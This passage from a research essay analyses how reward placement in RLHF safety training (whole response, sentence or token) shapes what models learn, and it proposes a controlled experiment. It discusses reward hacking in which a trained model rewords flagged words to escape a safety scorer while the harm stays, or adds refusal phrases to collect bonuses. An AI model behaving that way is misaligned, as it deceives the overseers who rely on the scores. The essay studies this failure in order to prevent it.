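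What the method can do is limit how much credit a single word attracts. In practice it doesn't assign separate token rewards. It multiplies the whole response's advantage by a factor for each token:

A(t) = A(response) × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w(t) ÷ average w)]

Here w(t) is the token's share, λ sets how much the shares matter, and clip keeps the ratio between two limits. This λ is unrelated to the one in advantage estimation. If λ is 0.5 and the limits are 0.5 and 2, for example, the factor ranges from 0.75 to 1.5, so a slur can receive at most twice as much blame as any other word in the response.

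But the sentence shares still come from deleting single words, so they have the same bias towards slurs as masking. When sentences affect the score in unrelated ways, the bargaining rule gives each a share in proportion to the strength of its influence. If a sentence with a slur has an influence of 0.6 and the three sentences of the plan have 0.1 each, the sentence with the slur gets two thirds of the penalty.

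In this simple case the rule also ignores the direction of the influence. A warning that improves the score gets the same share as a threat that worsens it by the same amount. Since all the factors are positive, every token in a penalised response receives some of the penalty, including those in the warning.

Chen and colleagues compared whole-response, sentence-only, token-only and two-stage rewards using the same reward model. This design is closer than most to the experiment needed here, but they mainly measured training stability. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective fluctuated less with sentence rewards than with token rewards, but the differences were smaller than the reported spread. In one run at a high learning rate, two older token-level methods collapsed and their own method did not.

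They tested safety only indirectly. On four sets of safety-related prompts, a general preference model favoured the two-stage method over ordinary training, for example by 52.5% to 43.4% on AdvBench. The two-stage method lost three of its eight comparisons with the two older token-level methods. The preference model belonged to the same family as the reward model used in training, and they did not count harmful answers, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method makes a model safer.

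Telescoping sentence rewards would also keep a content judge's score local. A 20-sentence response would need 20 ratings instead of one, and the judge would have to be reliable on unfinished text. But if a plan became harmful only in its fourth sentence, the penalty would fall on that sentence, even if it contained no alarming word.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would vary where the reward goes and keep everything else the same. Researchers would take one base model that often complies with harmful requests and one scorer that can rate a text at any point, then train three copies:

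- a sequence-level copy, which receives the score once at the end
- a sentence copy, which receives the change in score after each sentence
- a token copy, which receives the change after each token

In theory all three copies have the same best policy, so any differences must come from the path training takes. Separate penalties on the shortest harmful spans can change which response is best, so a fourth copy should receive them, with the same scorer marking the spans. Two more copies would test the fourth premise. One would receive a bonus placed on refusal phrases, and the other would receive an equal bonus for the whole response whenever it contains such a phrase.

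The scorer should have a moderate lexical share, measured before training. If it recognised every synonym, no copy could avoid the penalty by rewording, and if it recognised none, every copy would probably reword. Researchers should compare the copies at equal KL divergence from the base model, since Wu and colleagues' use of different KL weights may explain part of their result. Many of the requests should call for answers of several paragraphs, which the GPT-2 experiments couldn't test.

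The outcomes that matter are how often flagged words appear, how much harm the content would do, how useful the answers are, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. To keep surface cues from affecting the harm judge's ratings, a separate model could first remove refusal phrases and restate every response in the same plain vocabulary, with people checking a sample for changes in meaning. People should also rate some of the responses. They would need to rate about 350 from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 40% to 30%.

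| Premise | Measurement | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit lands on words | Substitution test and its converse on token advantages before training | Most of the blame disappears with a synonym and remains when only the harm is removed | The blame survives a synonym and disappears with the harm |
| The update suppresses words more than plans | Probabilities of fixed harmful texts before and after training, with the flagged word and with a synonym | Only the version with the flagged word becomes much less likely | Both versions become less likely by similar amounts |
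| Rewording is the easier escape | Flagged words and content harm throughout training | Flagged words fall steeply while harm stays about the same | Harm falls along with the flagged words |
| Bonuses on phrases buy the phrases | Refusal phrases, content harm without them, usefulness, and refusals of harmless requests | Phrases increase while harm stays the same, or harmless refusals rise | Harm falls without more harmless refusals or less useful answers |

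Comparing the sequence-level copy with the others shows how much of the rewording localisation causes. If the sequence-level copy rewords as much as the sentence and token copies, the scorer is causing the problem, and changing where the reward is applied won't help. If only the token copy rewords, developers could keep the scorer and reward whole sentences. If only the copy with separate span penalties rewords, the cause is asking for the shortest harmful span.
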